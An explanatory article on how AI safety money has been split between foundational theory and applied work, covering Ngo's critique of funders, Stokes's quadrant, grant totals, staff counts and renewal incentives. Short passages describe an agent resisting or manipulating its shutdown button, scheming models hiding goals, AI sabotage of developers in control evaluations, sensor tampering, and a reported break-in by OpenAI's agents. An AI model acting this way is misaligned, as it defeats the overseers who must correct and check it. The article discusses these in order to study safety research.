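# Funding foundational versus applied AI safety research

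## What is the claim, and what counts as foundational or applied safety research?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse, or pursuing goals that nobody wanted them to have. Much of the field works on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. People in the field have long disagreed about method. Some think researchers should first understand how intelligent systems work in general. Others try to improve the safety of systems that exist now or that companies expect to build soon. A few donors paid for much of the early field, so their preferences greatly influenced how it developed.

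Some researchers now think those tastes did real damage. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that alignment began as an attempt at deep science and turned into engineering on existing systems. He partly blames Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025), which in his view matched the size of its grants to the conventional prestige of the recipients. He thinks this disadvantaged the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which long led agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, including how they reason under limited computation and make decisions. Ngo now works on agent foundations himself and admits that readers could see his argument as self-interested. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, from February 2026, he called it a significant mistake that Open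 Philanthropy and others, including his past self, had pushed so hard for engagement with machine learning's way of framing the problem.

Ngo also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founding researcher, as calling it a "huge, huge mistake" that more money did not go to alignment while the field was small and unproven. But Ngo says he is unsure which period Yudkowsky meant or whom he blamed. The remark is also about alignment money in general, so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky holds the fuller claim below.

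### The claim in four parts

The strongest version goes beyond a complaint about grants. On this version, early money for understanding intelligent systems would have let people steer AI, meaning that they could have changed which kind of system companies built, or in what order they developed its parts, as opposed to changing only the speed. For that to be right, four things have to hold:

1. Funders and researchers withheld money and effort from foundational research because of incentives, such as prestige or the wish for quick and visible results.
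2. More money would have produced real understanding.
3. The understanding would have come before the design of AI systems was settled.
4. The developers of AI would have used it.

Only the statement about incentives concerns what actually happened, and records can only partly settle it. Grant databases can show that a subject got little money, but not that incentives were the reason, because a funder might have read the work and honestly judged it unpromising. The two explanations are hard to distinguish when a funder relies on other people's opinions. Ngo cites Daniel Dewey's 2017 explanation that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI modest support because agent foundations had won little backing among AI researchers. Ngo reads this as deference to people who did not yet take the risk seriously, but it could equally be read as a reasonable use of expert opinion about a subject that outsiders find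 hard to assess.

The other three statements are counterfactual. Someone who gives even odds to each, assuming the ones before it hold, ends up with a one-in-eight chance that all three are true. Defenders can reasonably reply, as Ngo does, by appealing to hits-based giving, the practice of accepting that most grants will fail for the sake of a few enormous successes. A one-in-eight chance of steering AI would have been an excellent purchase at 2015 prices. So the more modest claim that funders passed up a good bet can hold even if each statement is quite doubtful, but not if any one of them has a probability near zero.

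A reader replying to Ngo's retrospective doubted that more money would have produced understanding, arguing that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo answered that motion must have looked just as messy before Newton. Both positions are speculative because nobody has yet found such a theory, and the history of other sciences has examples that support each.

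When the understanding is needed depends on what it is for. If the aim was to steer, the deadline was lock-in, when one technical design has gained so many advantages from use that switching to another is very hard. But in *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, the second post of his series, Ngo gives a different reason for his present enthusiasm. He hopes that agent foundations will help align neural networks that companies build without understanding them. On that plan, the theory can arrive long after the design has settled, as long as it arrives before the systems become too capable to correct. Because the plan could succeed even if steering was never possible, it doesn't support the historical claim.

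Developers would have needed to see the results before they could use them, and Ngo's second post praises MIRI for keeping its research private by default, out of concern that it might speed up AI. That policy may have been prudent, but it is in tension with the idea that companies would adopt the theory and build AI differently. Developers might also have used the theory for the wrong purpose, since a good theory of intelligence could well make AI systems more capable. Another commenter asked Ngo what an insight useful for alignment but useless for capabilities would look like. Ngo replied to a similar worry that he has intuitions about why this work favours alignment, but that he still has to make the case to people who don't share them.

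This argument assumes that the methods people did fund won't be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies were good enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If he is right, foundational research may have been neglected without much harm. The article's own position is that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved.

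### Foundational and applied research

Foundational research aims to explain how learning, reasoning or goal-directed systems work in general, whether or not it soon yields a usable safety method. Applied safety research aims to measure or improve the safety of current AI systems or ones expected soon. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, lists influential work of each kind.

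Their foundational example is the theory of corrigibility, which is about how to design an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number attached to each outcome. Its designers give it one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutdown and takes over when someone presses a button. The agent then has a reason to keep people away from the button if it expects more utility from normal operation, or to trick someone into pressing it if it expects more from shutdown. The designers can remove both incentives by adding a correction that makes the two expected utilities equal, but then the agent has no reason to keep the button working. This analysis doesn't involve a trained network. The problem applies to any agent of this kind, and solving it would not by itself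 make any existing product safer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of applied research. People compare a model's answers, and the developers train the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. OpenAI used the method on its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Ngo's second post quotes the company's finding that its labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. That is a large and immediate improvement in how well a system does what people ask, but it came with no general account of why the training works or when it would fail. Because the method also made the product much better, Ngo disputes whether such work differs from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able whatever its effect on safety.

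### Stokes's two questions

The political scientist Donald Stokes argued against placing basic and applied research, such as these two examples, at opposite ends of a line with everything else in between. He was criticizing the view of Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research and whose 1945 report, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, shaped postwar science policy. According to Stokes's *Completing the Bush Model*, Bush held that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, that basic research nonetheless drives technology, and that applied research drives out pure research when people mix the two. The last idea closely resembles the complaint that safety researchers now make about their own field.

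Stokes's counterexample was Louis Pasteur, who wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level in order to deal with spoiled wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. On a line from basic to applied research, Pasteur would have to be at both ends. Stokes therefore replaced the line with two questions, whether the work seeks fundamental understanding and whether it seeks use. Pasteur's work sought both. Niels Bohr sought only understanding with his model of the atom, while Thomas Edison, who wouldn't let his staff spend five minutes on the deeper meaning of what they found, sought only use. Stokes didn't name the remaining category, work that seeks neither, but insisted that it isn't empty. The University of Notre Dame's *Pasteurs Quadrant* gives birdwatching as an example.

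Stokes was writing about physics, biology and industry, so placing AI safety work on his grid takes some interpretation. A reasonable attempt looks like this:

| Type of work | Seeks general understanding? | Seeks use? | Nearest box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Yes | Yes in purpose, often not in daily practice | Pasteur, shading into Bohr |
| Interpretability that explains how networks compute | Yes | Usually | Pasteur |
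| Interpretability as a monitoring tool | Little | Yes | Edison |
| Evaluations | Usually little | Yes | Edison, with exceptions |
| Training methods | Usually little | Yes | Edison |

Agent foundations is harder to classify than its reputation suggests. MIRI took it up to make AI safe, a motive as practical as Pasteur's. Yet according to Ngo's second post, Yudkowsky warned people in 2018 against drawing direct links from MIRI's research to its applications. One early contributor, replying to the retrospective, called the subject "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, without much connection to the AIs that companies are now developing. Stokes classified research by what inspires it, so two people proving the same theorem can fall into different categories.

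Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do, and people use them to judge its risks. Most answer a practical question about a particular model, but some reveal facts that may apply more broadly. Anthropic's *Language models (mostly) know what they know* examined whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, and Ngo singles it out as an interesting scientific finding. Training methods can also start from theory. Several researchers first justified human-feedback training as a step towards more principled schemes for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, though the engineering soon developed separately from that theory.

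*Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* points out that Stokes never argued that Pasteur's box was the most important or told governments to favour work that fits it. His grid is useful here mainly because it shows that a project can score high on both understanding and use, so a funder who wants one needn't always give up the other.

### Where interpretability goes, and why it matters

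Most of the difficulty in counting foundational work comes from interpretability, which is research that explains a trained network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classify it under "lack of monitoring", with examples such as checks on saliency maps, which are images that highlight the parts of an input that most affected a network's output. Using such a tool to catch a faulty model is applied work, but examining the same network to learn how networks in general represent concepts is foundational, even though it may involve much of the same software. Ngo calls agent foundations the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific progress, but he thinks some parts of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reconstruct a network's computations in detail, could lead to a scientific revolution.

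An invented safety budget of $100 might include $5 for agent foundations, $25 for interpretability that seeks general explanations, $10 for interpretability tools used in monitoring, and $60 for evaluations and training methods. The foundational share is 5% if only agent foundations counts, 30% if explanatory interpretability counts too, and 40% if all interpretability counts. The same budget seems to neglect foundational research at 5% but not at 40%. By the definition above, explanatory interpretability is foundational and monitoring tools are applied, so the foundational share is 30%. Real grant descriptions seldom separate the two this clearly.

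The same thing happens in arguments about results. A commenter on the retrospective argued that there are fruitful lines of research besides agent foundations, and listed some technical safety research that seemed real to them, including game theory for many agents and the use of causal graphs to define what an agent is. Ngo replied that he considered at least those two to be agent foundations.

How broadly AI safety is defined matters too. For their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched mostly indexed journals and conferences in November 2023, and left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, the websites where much of agent theory appears. The largest group of papers they found deals with noisy data and outliers, while the category that contains corrigibility is the smallest of eight, so agent theory looks marginal. Their ranking describes peer-reviewed safety research well, but it is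 much less informative about the community that Ngo is criticising.

Another reason to take interpretability seriously as foundational work also weakens the historical claim. Stokes observed that modern science often explains phenomena that exist only in technology. His example was Irving Langmuir, who won a Nobel Prize for working out the physics of surfaces that no scientist had seen until they appeared in General Electric's electronic components. Large neural networks seem to be a similar case. If so, no amount of funding in 2010 could have produced some of the understanding people now want, because the networks did not exist yet. This objection does not apply to agent foundations, which studies idealised agents and does not need a network to examine.

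### Who pays

Four kinds of funder support this work, and they want different things from it. Philanthropies can pay for research that has no customer, but they may still set terms. Open Philanthropy, for example, has run a funding programme specifically for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser instead sought donors who would let it try odd things without exhaustively justifying each one. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers directly and have products that those researchers can improve. Governments fund research through grants and their own agencies, such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Universities contribute salaries and students' time, and they reward publishable papers. The four also fund one another's work. Open Philanthropy has given money to university groups and, in 2017,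 to OpenAI, so sorting spending by who paid gives different totals from sorting it by who did the research.

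## Where has AI safety money gone?

Until 2015 a few private donors paid for nearly all work on AI safety, and their gifts were modest. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks when the organisation began funding the field. The first large gift came in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams through an open competition. The average grant was roughly $190,000, enough to fund a project but not a lasting institution.

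### Open Philanthropy becomes the main funder

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune began with Facebook, gave the same institute $1 million at around that time, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Their foundation, Open Philanthropy, made AI risk a major priority in 2016 and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. One estimate puts spending on the whole field in 2017 at about $9 million, which can't include the full OpenAI grant. Another estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where giving does the most good, spent about $40 million in 2019. A third gives a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The field clearly grew, but these estimates can't support a growth rate because they use different definitions.

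Much of the early money supported research indirectly. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy mainly funded training programmes and young research centres, and left them a lot of freedom to choose their approach. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. The programme now takes around 100 scholars several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Whether a grant like this supports foundational or applied research depends on what the trainees go on to do.

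The funders' grant databases allow a better count for 2022. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety that year. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, granted about $32 million between February and August. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mainly on the fortune of the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in small grants, gave about $5 million. Of the $117 million total, Open Philanthropy supplied 62% and FTX 27%, so about 90% of the money came from two fortunes.

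FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund closed. Many recipients of grants made after mid-August had to return the money, and even the $32 million may overstate what grantees received. The fund had backed at least some theory, including $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's work on alignment theory at Cornell University. Its collapse removed the only philanthropic funder of AI safety anywhere near Open Philanthropy in size.

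Single-year figures can also be misleading because funders often record a multi-year grant under a single year. Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, covered five years but appears entirely under 2021. A lower total the following year doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had less to spend.

### Companies and governments since 2023

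AI companies were already paying for a substantial amount of safety research by 2023, but nobody outside them knew how much. One estimator guessed the size of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller firm Conjecture, multiplied by typical salaries, then doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. This gave an estimate of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The central figure is a little under half of what Open Philanthropy gave in 2022. The estimator thought it was probably too low, since companies use far more computing power per researcher than non-profits do.

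Governments have also funded AI safety research. America's National Science Foundation announced $20 million for it over 2023 and 2024, though $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Britain's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total and has made its first 60 awards, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Companies also contribute to the project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* pledges it $7.5 million, which the £27 million probably already includes.

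### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Its grants for technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a 2024 figure of $168 million, but for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together. Both 2024 figures can be right if the smaller is part of the larger, in which case technical research was only about 27% of the wider total. Comparing the $168 million with the $157 million for 2025 would wrongly suggest that spending on technical research fell.

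| Source of money | Period | Amount | What the amount leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | 2024 | $46 million | Security, fieldbuilding, policy |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2024 | $168 million | Policy and other AI work |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | 2025 | $157 million | Security, fieldbuilding, policy |
| Alignment Project, all partners | Whole programme so far | £27 million | UK AISI's own research |
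| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | One grant | $7.5 million | OpenAI's own safety teams |

In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not grow dramatically that year, because he wanted staff to spend time helping to create organisations that could absorb more money later. By July the funder had made a single grant of $160 million, more than all its 2025 technical safety grants combined. In September it opened a call for founders. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes this as a search for people to take on critical problems that nobody owns. *Open Thread 451*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists funding of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The full-year total for 2026 will probably be well above the 2025 total, though the largest grant may cover several years.

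The companies' internal spending is by far the largest gap in these totals. Berger mentions that some people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the big AI companies. If each such researcher costs an employer $2 million a year, 80 of them cost $160 million, again more than Coefficient Giving's entire technical safety programme in 2025. The figure of 80 is invented, but it is not unreasonably high for several companies combined. Philanthropic records may well therefore cover less than half of what the world spends on technical safety. The missing spending pays for people who work next to commercial products, so including it would almost certainly lower the foundational share.

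### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Berger attributes the 2025 jump partly to a public call for research proposals. His staff had concluded that more capable models were making experimental safety work easier, and that the field now lacked money and people rather than useful research paradigms. They responded with Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and could pay for anything from computing credits to a new research institute. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. The funder aimed to respond to summaries within two weeks and to decide on full proposals in about two months.

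Open Philanthropy's funding call listed 21 research areas in five clusters. It marked its favourites, as well as some areas where it would set a high bar and advised applicants to choose something else if they could.

| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
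| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Only the two areas under "trust from first principles" are clearly theoretical. One of them, a favourite, is estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of a billion, a tester who samples a million conversations will almost certainly see nothing. Researchers try to estimate the probability from the structure of the network's internal activity instead, and they can check their methods on less rare events that ordinary sampling can catch. The other area is inductive biases, the tendencies that make training settle on one solution when several would fit the data. It includes the question of how likely training is to produce scheming, in which a model hides its real goals until it can act on them.

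Two areas out of 21 is about 10%. Adding conceptual work on AI risk and "moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people raises the count to four, or 19%, although not every moonshot would be theory. Including two of the transparency areas, which also aim mostly at explanation, brings it to six, or 29%. One is finding the features that networks use to represent things, and the other is building small models that reproduce some puzzle found in large ones. These percentages are shares of the list, not of the money, because Open Philanthropy set no budget for each area. It also admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators already knew.

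Open Philanthropy's requirements for applicants varied widely. For control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if an AI were trying to sabotage its developers, it wanted realistic and valuable tasks, one team to design the safeguards and a second team to attack them. A competent engineer could tell from the description whether a proposal qualified. Applicants proposing theoretical work on inductive biases had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions, check that real neural networks didn't commonly violate the theoretical claims, and explain how the results could apply to systems such as language models. Open Philanthropy preferred experiments to mathematics wherever experiments could answer the question. This rule is sensible for a theory of deep learning, but much of the existing work on idealised agents would not meet it.

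Open Philanthropy listed research on the nature of agency and intelligence, the part of its list closest to agent foundations, as a subtopic of conceptual work. Applicants needed a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult questions, and ideally some way to connect their ideas with experiments. Open Philanthropy set this high bar because it thought the subject had long had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because it feared that it lacked the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It set a high bar for moonshots for much the same reasons, but offered planning grants of three to six months so that people could work up a full proposal.

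This is good evidence that the largest funder discouraged agent foundations in 2025, but weak evidence about 2015. It is also odd, because in the same call the funder argues that many current techniques will probably fail on systems far beyond human ability, and that making such systems trustworthy seems to require fundamental research towards a more principled theory. The funder concedes in a footnote that such work often takes years or decades to become useful, but says it could still be ready in time if AI takes many years to become dangerously capable, society slows development down, or AI assistants do much of the theoretical work.

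### Money for foundational groups

Some foundational groups found money elsewhere. Timaeus studies how structure develops inside networks as they train, using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics. A 2025 public review of technical safety agendas lists three backers for that line of work: Manifund (a site where donors pick projects), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and EA Funds (which runs the Long-Term Future Fund). *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, written by one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, has a separate category for organisations doing mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. That recommender struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025 had more good ones than the fund could support.

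Resolution, a non-profit formerly called Sequent, received a $160 million grant. It plans to combine alignment theory with what it calls rigorous empirical work. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Berger calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet." The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution has since merged with Timaeus and is approaching 30 staff, according to *Open Thread 445* on Astral Codex Ten.

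For comparison, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports a year's commitments of over $30 million from several funders to FAR.AI, an established safety group. Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrusted AI systems, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Not all of Resolution's money will go to theory, and its announcement doesn't give a split. If half the base went to theory, that would be $54 million, more than Coefficient Giving spent on all technical safety research in 2024.

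This grant makes it hard to claim that funders still refuse to pay for foundational work, but it is weaker evidence about whether they were wrong to refuse earlier. In its launch announcement, Resolution argued that theory makes research easier to automate, because principles help researchers choose which directions to pursue. It argued for acting now because frontier AI systems have only recently become able to make non-trivial progress on theory. This is the third route in Open Philanthropy's footnote, and it wasn't available in 2015. Someone could therefore consistently think that agent foundations was a poor use of money then and that alignment theory is a good one now.

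### Counting researchers instead of dollars

Staff numbers are another way to estimate the foundational share. The 2025 review divides technical safety into 74 agendas and gives rough counts of full-time staff for 63 of them, usually as a range such as 10 to 50. Taking the midpoint of each range and counting "100+" as 100 gives a total of 2,007 people.

The reviewers give no headcount for agent foundations, but they name at least eight people who work on it, so 10 is a reasonable guess. That brings the total to 2,017. The learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents from learning theory, has three people. On the narrow definition, foundational research therefore has 13 people, or about 0.6% of the total.

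The section on "white-box" safety, which is nearly all interpretability, adds 659 people, bringing the total to 672 of 2,017, or about 33%. Only the explanatory part of interpretability is foundational, so the best estimate lies between the figures with and without this section. Five agendas, with 305 people in total, look mainly explanatory: reverse engineering of networks (150 people), sparse coding, which breaks a network's activity into separate concepts (75), the geometry of representations (30), learning dynamics (30) and causal abstraction (20).

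| What counts as foundational | People | Share of 2,017 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda | 13 | 0.6% |
| Those plus explanatory interpretability | 318 | 16% |
| Those plus all white-box work | 672 | 33% |

None of these numbers is precise. The broad share would be 17% if every white-box agenda were at the bottom of its headcount range and everything else were at the top, and 56% if the reverse were true. The reviewers also seem to count some people more than once, because "other interpretability" and "pragmatic interpretability" have the same range, 30 to 60, and their entries begin with the same names. Ten of the agendas without headcounts fall outside the foundational categories, including the routine work of aligning models after their main training, which the reviewers say most of the industry funds. If those ten employed another 500 people, the broad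 share would drop from 33% to about 27%.

The narrow share is much more robust, even though it depends on a guess. If agent foundations had 50 people, the share would be 2.6%. Counting all nine of the review's theory agendas, with 10 people for agent foundations as before, gives about 54 people, or 2.7%. So on any plausible reading of the data, critics are right that the field put very little effort into the theory of agents. To say the same of foundational research in general, they would have to explain why a few hundred people trying to work out how neural networks compute don't count as foundational researchers.

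Theory's share of spending in 2025 was probably even smaller than its share of people, because a theorist mostly needs a salary, whereas people who experiment on large models also need a lot of computing power. Theory's share of people may soon rise. Resolution has been growing quickly, and the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute that aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. That could double the number of people working on theory in a year, from a base of about 54.

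The review's lists of funders are less complete than its headcounts. It names funders for only two of the nine theory agendas. The learning-theoretic agenda has several, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies. The other, funded by UK AISI, tries to prove what a safety method would guarantee with unlimited resources. By contrast, the review lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly". An agenda with no funder listed may still have had money, since small groups often live on personal grants and savings, but the gap suggests that no large funder had adopted the work.

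### How few independent funders there are

A list of funders makes the field look more diverse than it is, because some of them get much of their money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and a quarter of the budget for the National Science Foundation's programme. It is also Resolution's only funder for now, and its grant to Resolution includes a small budget for grants to others, so some researchers will soon be applying to Resolution for Coefficient Giving's money. If Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge a subject, researchers in it have fewer other sources of funding than the list suggests.

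Coefficient Giving is trying to bring in other donors. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz, more than double the previous year's amount. That figure covers all its causes, and the couple still supplied most of the budget. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that new AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. The $40 billion is a modelled figure for giving to all causes, and nobody has promised a specific share of it to safety research.

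Such new donors would make the field less dependent on one couple but more dependent on one industry. Stan points out that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents, relies on Coefficient Giving's money, and worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth. Existing funders are also exposed to the industry's fortunes. By November 2025, Tuna and Moskovitz had moved their stake in Anthropic, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle so that any significant return would go to philanthropy.

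Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both stand to lose a lot if that happens. One commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That may be true of funding for evaluations of the newest models, but it is less convincing for foundational research. A long slowdown is one of the few situations in which slow theoretical work would have time to produce useful results, and it could come just when donors had the least to give.

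## Why do funders and researchers move toward nearer-term work?

If grants go to people with results to show and jobs mostly go to engineers, foundational research can lose funding and the field will drift toward nearer-term work, even when everyone in it respects theory. Researchers have described several incentives of this kind, but the evidence for them is uneven. An experiment in medicine gives some support to the claim that reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas, and Open Philanthropy's published criteria support the claim that funders struggle to judge speculative theory. Most of the other evidence is testimony, often from people who want the funding to be allocated differently.

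### Visible output and renewal

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024), an alignment researcher who favours mathematical theory, claimed that most safety researchers work on easy problems rather than on the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He mostly took the claim as given and tried to explain how the situation had come about.

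He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, on short grants. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Nobody in the story behaves unreasonably. Funders can easily see that Bob has produced something, even though it is very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity.

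The following numbers are invented to illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose a field starts with 100 foundational and 100 applied researchers. Each year, a foundational researcher has a 0.1 chance of producing something a funder can see, and an applied researcher has a 0.6 chance. If funders renew only those with visible output, three yearly rounds would leave an average of 100 × 0.1³ = 0.1 foundational researchers and 100 × 0.6³ = 21.6 applied ones. There is about a 90% chance that none of the foundational researchers would be left.

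If the funder also renews half of the people who had nothing to show, a foundational researcher's yearly chance of staying rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and an applied researcher's to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. After three rounds, about 17 foundational and 51 applied researchers remain.

| Who gets renewed | Foundational researchers left | Applied researchers left | Foundational share |
|---|---|---|---|
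| Only those with visible output | 0.1 | 21.6 | 0.5% |
| Also half of those without | 17 | 51 | 25% |
| Also nine in ten of those without | 75 | 88 | 46% |

The figures are illustrative, not estimates of real renewal rates. The funder in this example has no opinion about foundational research, and the calculation doesn't include the value of the work, so the result would be the same even if one foundational researcher's work were as valuable as the work of ten applied researchers.

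The table follows a single intake, but a real field keeps recruiting. If 100 foundational and 100 applied researchers joined every year, then under the strict rule foundational researchers would stay for an average of 1.1 years (1 ÷ 0.9) and applied researchers for 2.5 years (1 ÷ 0.4). Foundational researchers would eventually make up about 31% of the field. Renewing half of the researchers without output would double both averages, so the field would be larger, but the foundational share would still be about 31%.

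Agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda together had only about 0.6% of technical safety staff in 2025. Given the model's renewal chances, renewal decisions alone can't explain such a low share. Even if theorists never produced anything visible, they would still make up 29% of the field. A share of 0.6% would require roughly 70 applied newcomers for every foundational one. If the model is roughly right, most of the shortage comes from few people entering foundational work rather than from people losing grants, although newcomers may well choose a subject with their next grant in mind.

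This kind of selection also depends on how visible the results are, regardless of how deep the question is. Someone who studies how a network computes can often show a diagram or a working demonstration within months. Explanatory interpretability may therefore be about as likely to have its funding renewed as applied work, even though it is foundational. That would fit the 2025 headcounts, which show far more people working on it than on the theory of agents.

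### Are the tractable problems the right ones?

Wentworth admits that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on, so the dominance of applied work is not itself a sign that anything went wrong.

Defenders of the field reply that choosing tractable problems is sound prioritisation. Suppose that solving a hard problem is worth 100 units and a year's work has a 1% chance of doing it, while solving an easier problem is worth 5 units and a year's work has a 40% chance. The expected values are 1 and 2, so the easier problem is the better choice. Wentworth would presumably answer that 5 units is far too high, since he thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem that is likely to be a bottleneck. If the easier problem were worth less than 2.5 units, the hard problem would be the better choice. Studying incentives can't settle this disagreement, because it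 is about whether results on today's systems will still be useful for much more capable ones.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an earlier essay, makes a version of the tractability argument about the mathematical work of Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team. It points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude hacks, and predicts that alignment will progress the same way. That is a reasonable inference, but progress in deep learning has mostly meant making systems more capable. Failed experiments are usually easy to spot in that work, but some alignment failures might not be.

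Wentworth illustrates his psychological explanation with one such failure. He imagines a newcomer called Carol, who notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would see the problem, so nobody could fix it by trial and error. Carol briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors. She sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to easier questions. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which will then solve the harder problems.

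People do sometimes avoid problems for this reason, but the explanation is almost impossible to test. Wentworth says that someone who is flinching can always find a rationalisation, and will quickly find another if argued out of the first. If he is right, a researcher who has thought carefully and decided to rely on help from near-term AI looks the same as one who is making excuses. Relying on that help is also part of the case that Resolution and its funder now make for alignment theory, so the idea isn't limited to people who avoid hard problems.

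Users of LessWrong, where the post appeared, came back to it in their review of the best posts of 2024. They disagreed sharply about it:

- One reviewer scored it −4, arguing that the field was growing every year, agent foundations included, and that much of the supposed streetlighting was correct prioritisation by tractability. This reviewer also thought that most of the post amounted to a complaint that other researchers had different tastes, but accepted that people at AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.
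- Another disliked what they called armchair psychologising about opponents, and found "recruit smarter people" an uninteresting remedy.
- A more favourable reviewer scored it +4 and praised its accounts of flinching and recruitment, but thought that researchers with good taste can also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the central problem at all.

The −4 reviewer also repeated a point the researcher Leo Gao had made in the comments, that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. If so, the share of researchers who choose easier problems matters less than whether the few who want to work on harder ones can make a living.

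Grant records could test the selection argument better than speculation about motives. A funder that rewards only visible output should renew the grant of a theorist with a new theorem about as often as that of an engineer with a new tool. If it renews the theorist's grant less often, it is judging something besides output. A funder that cares about tractability should also value Alice's finding that a popular problem has no tractable approach, because it could save other people months of work.

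### Proposals that are hard to judge

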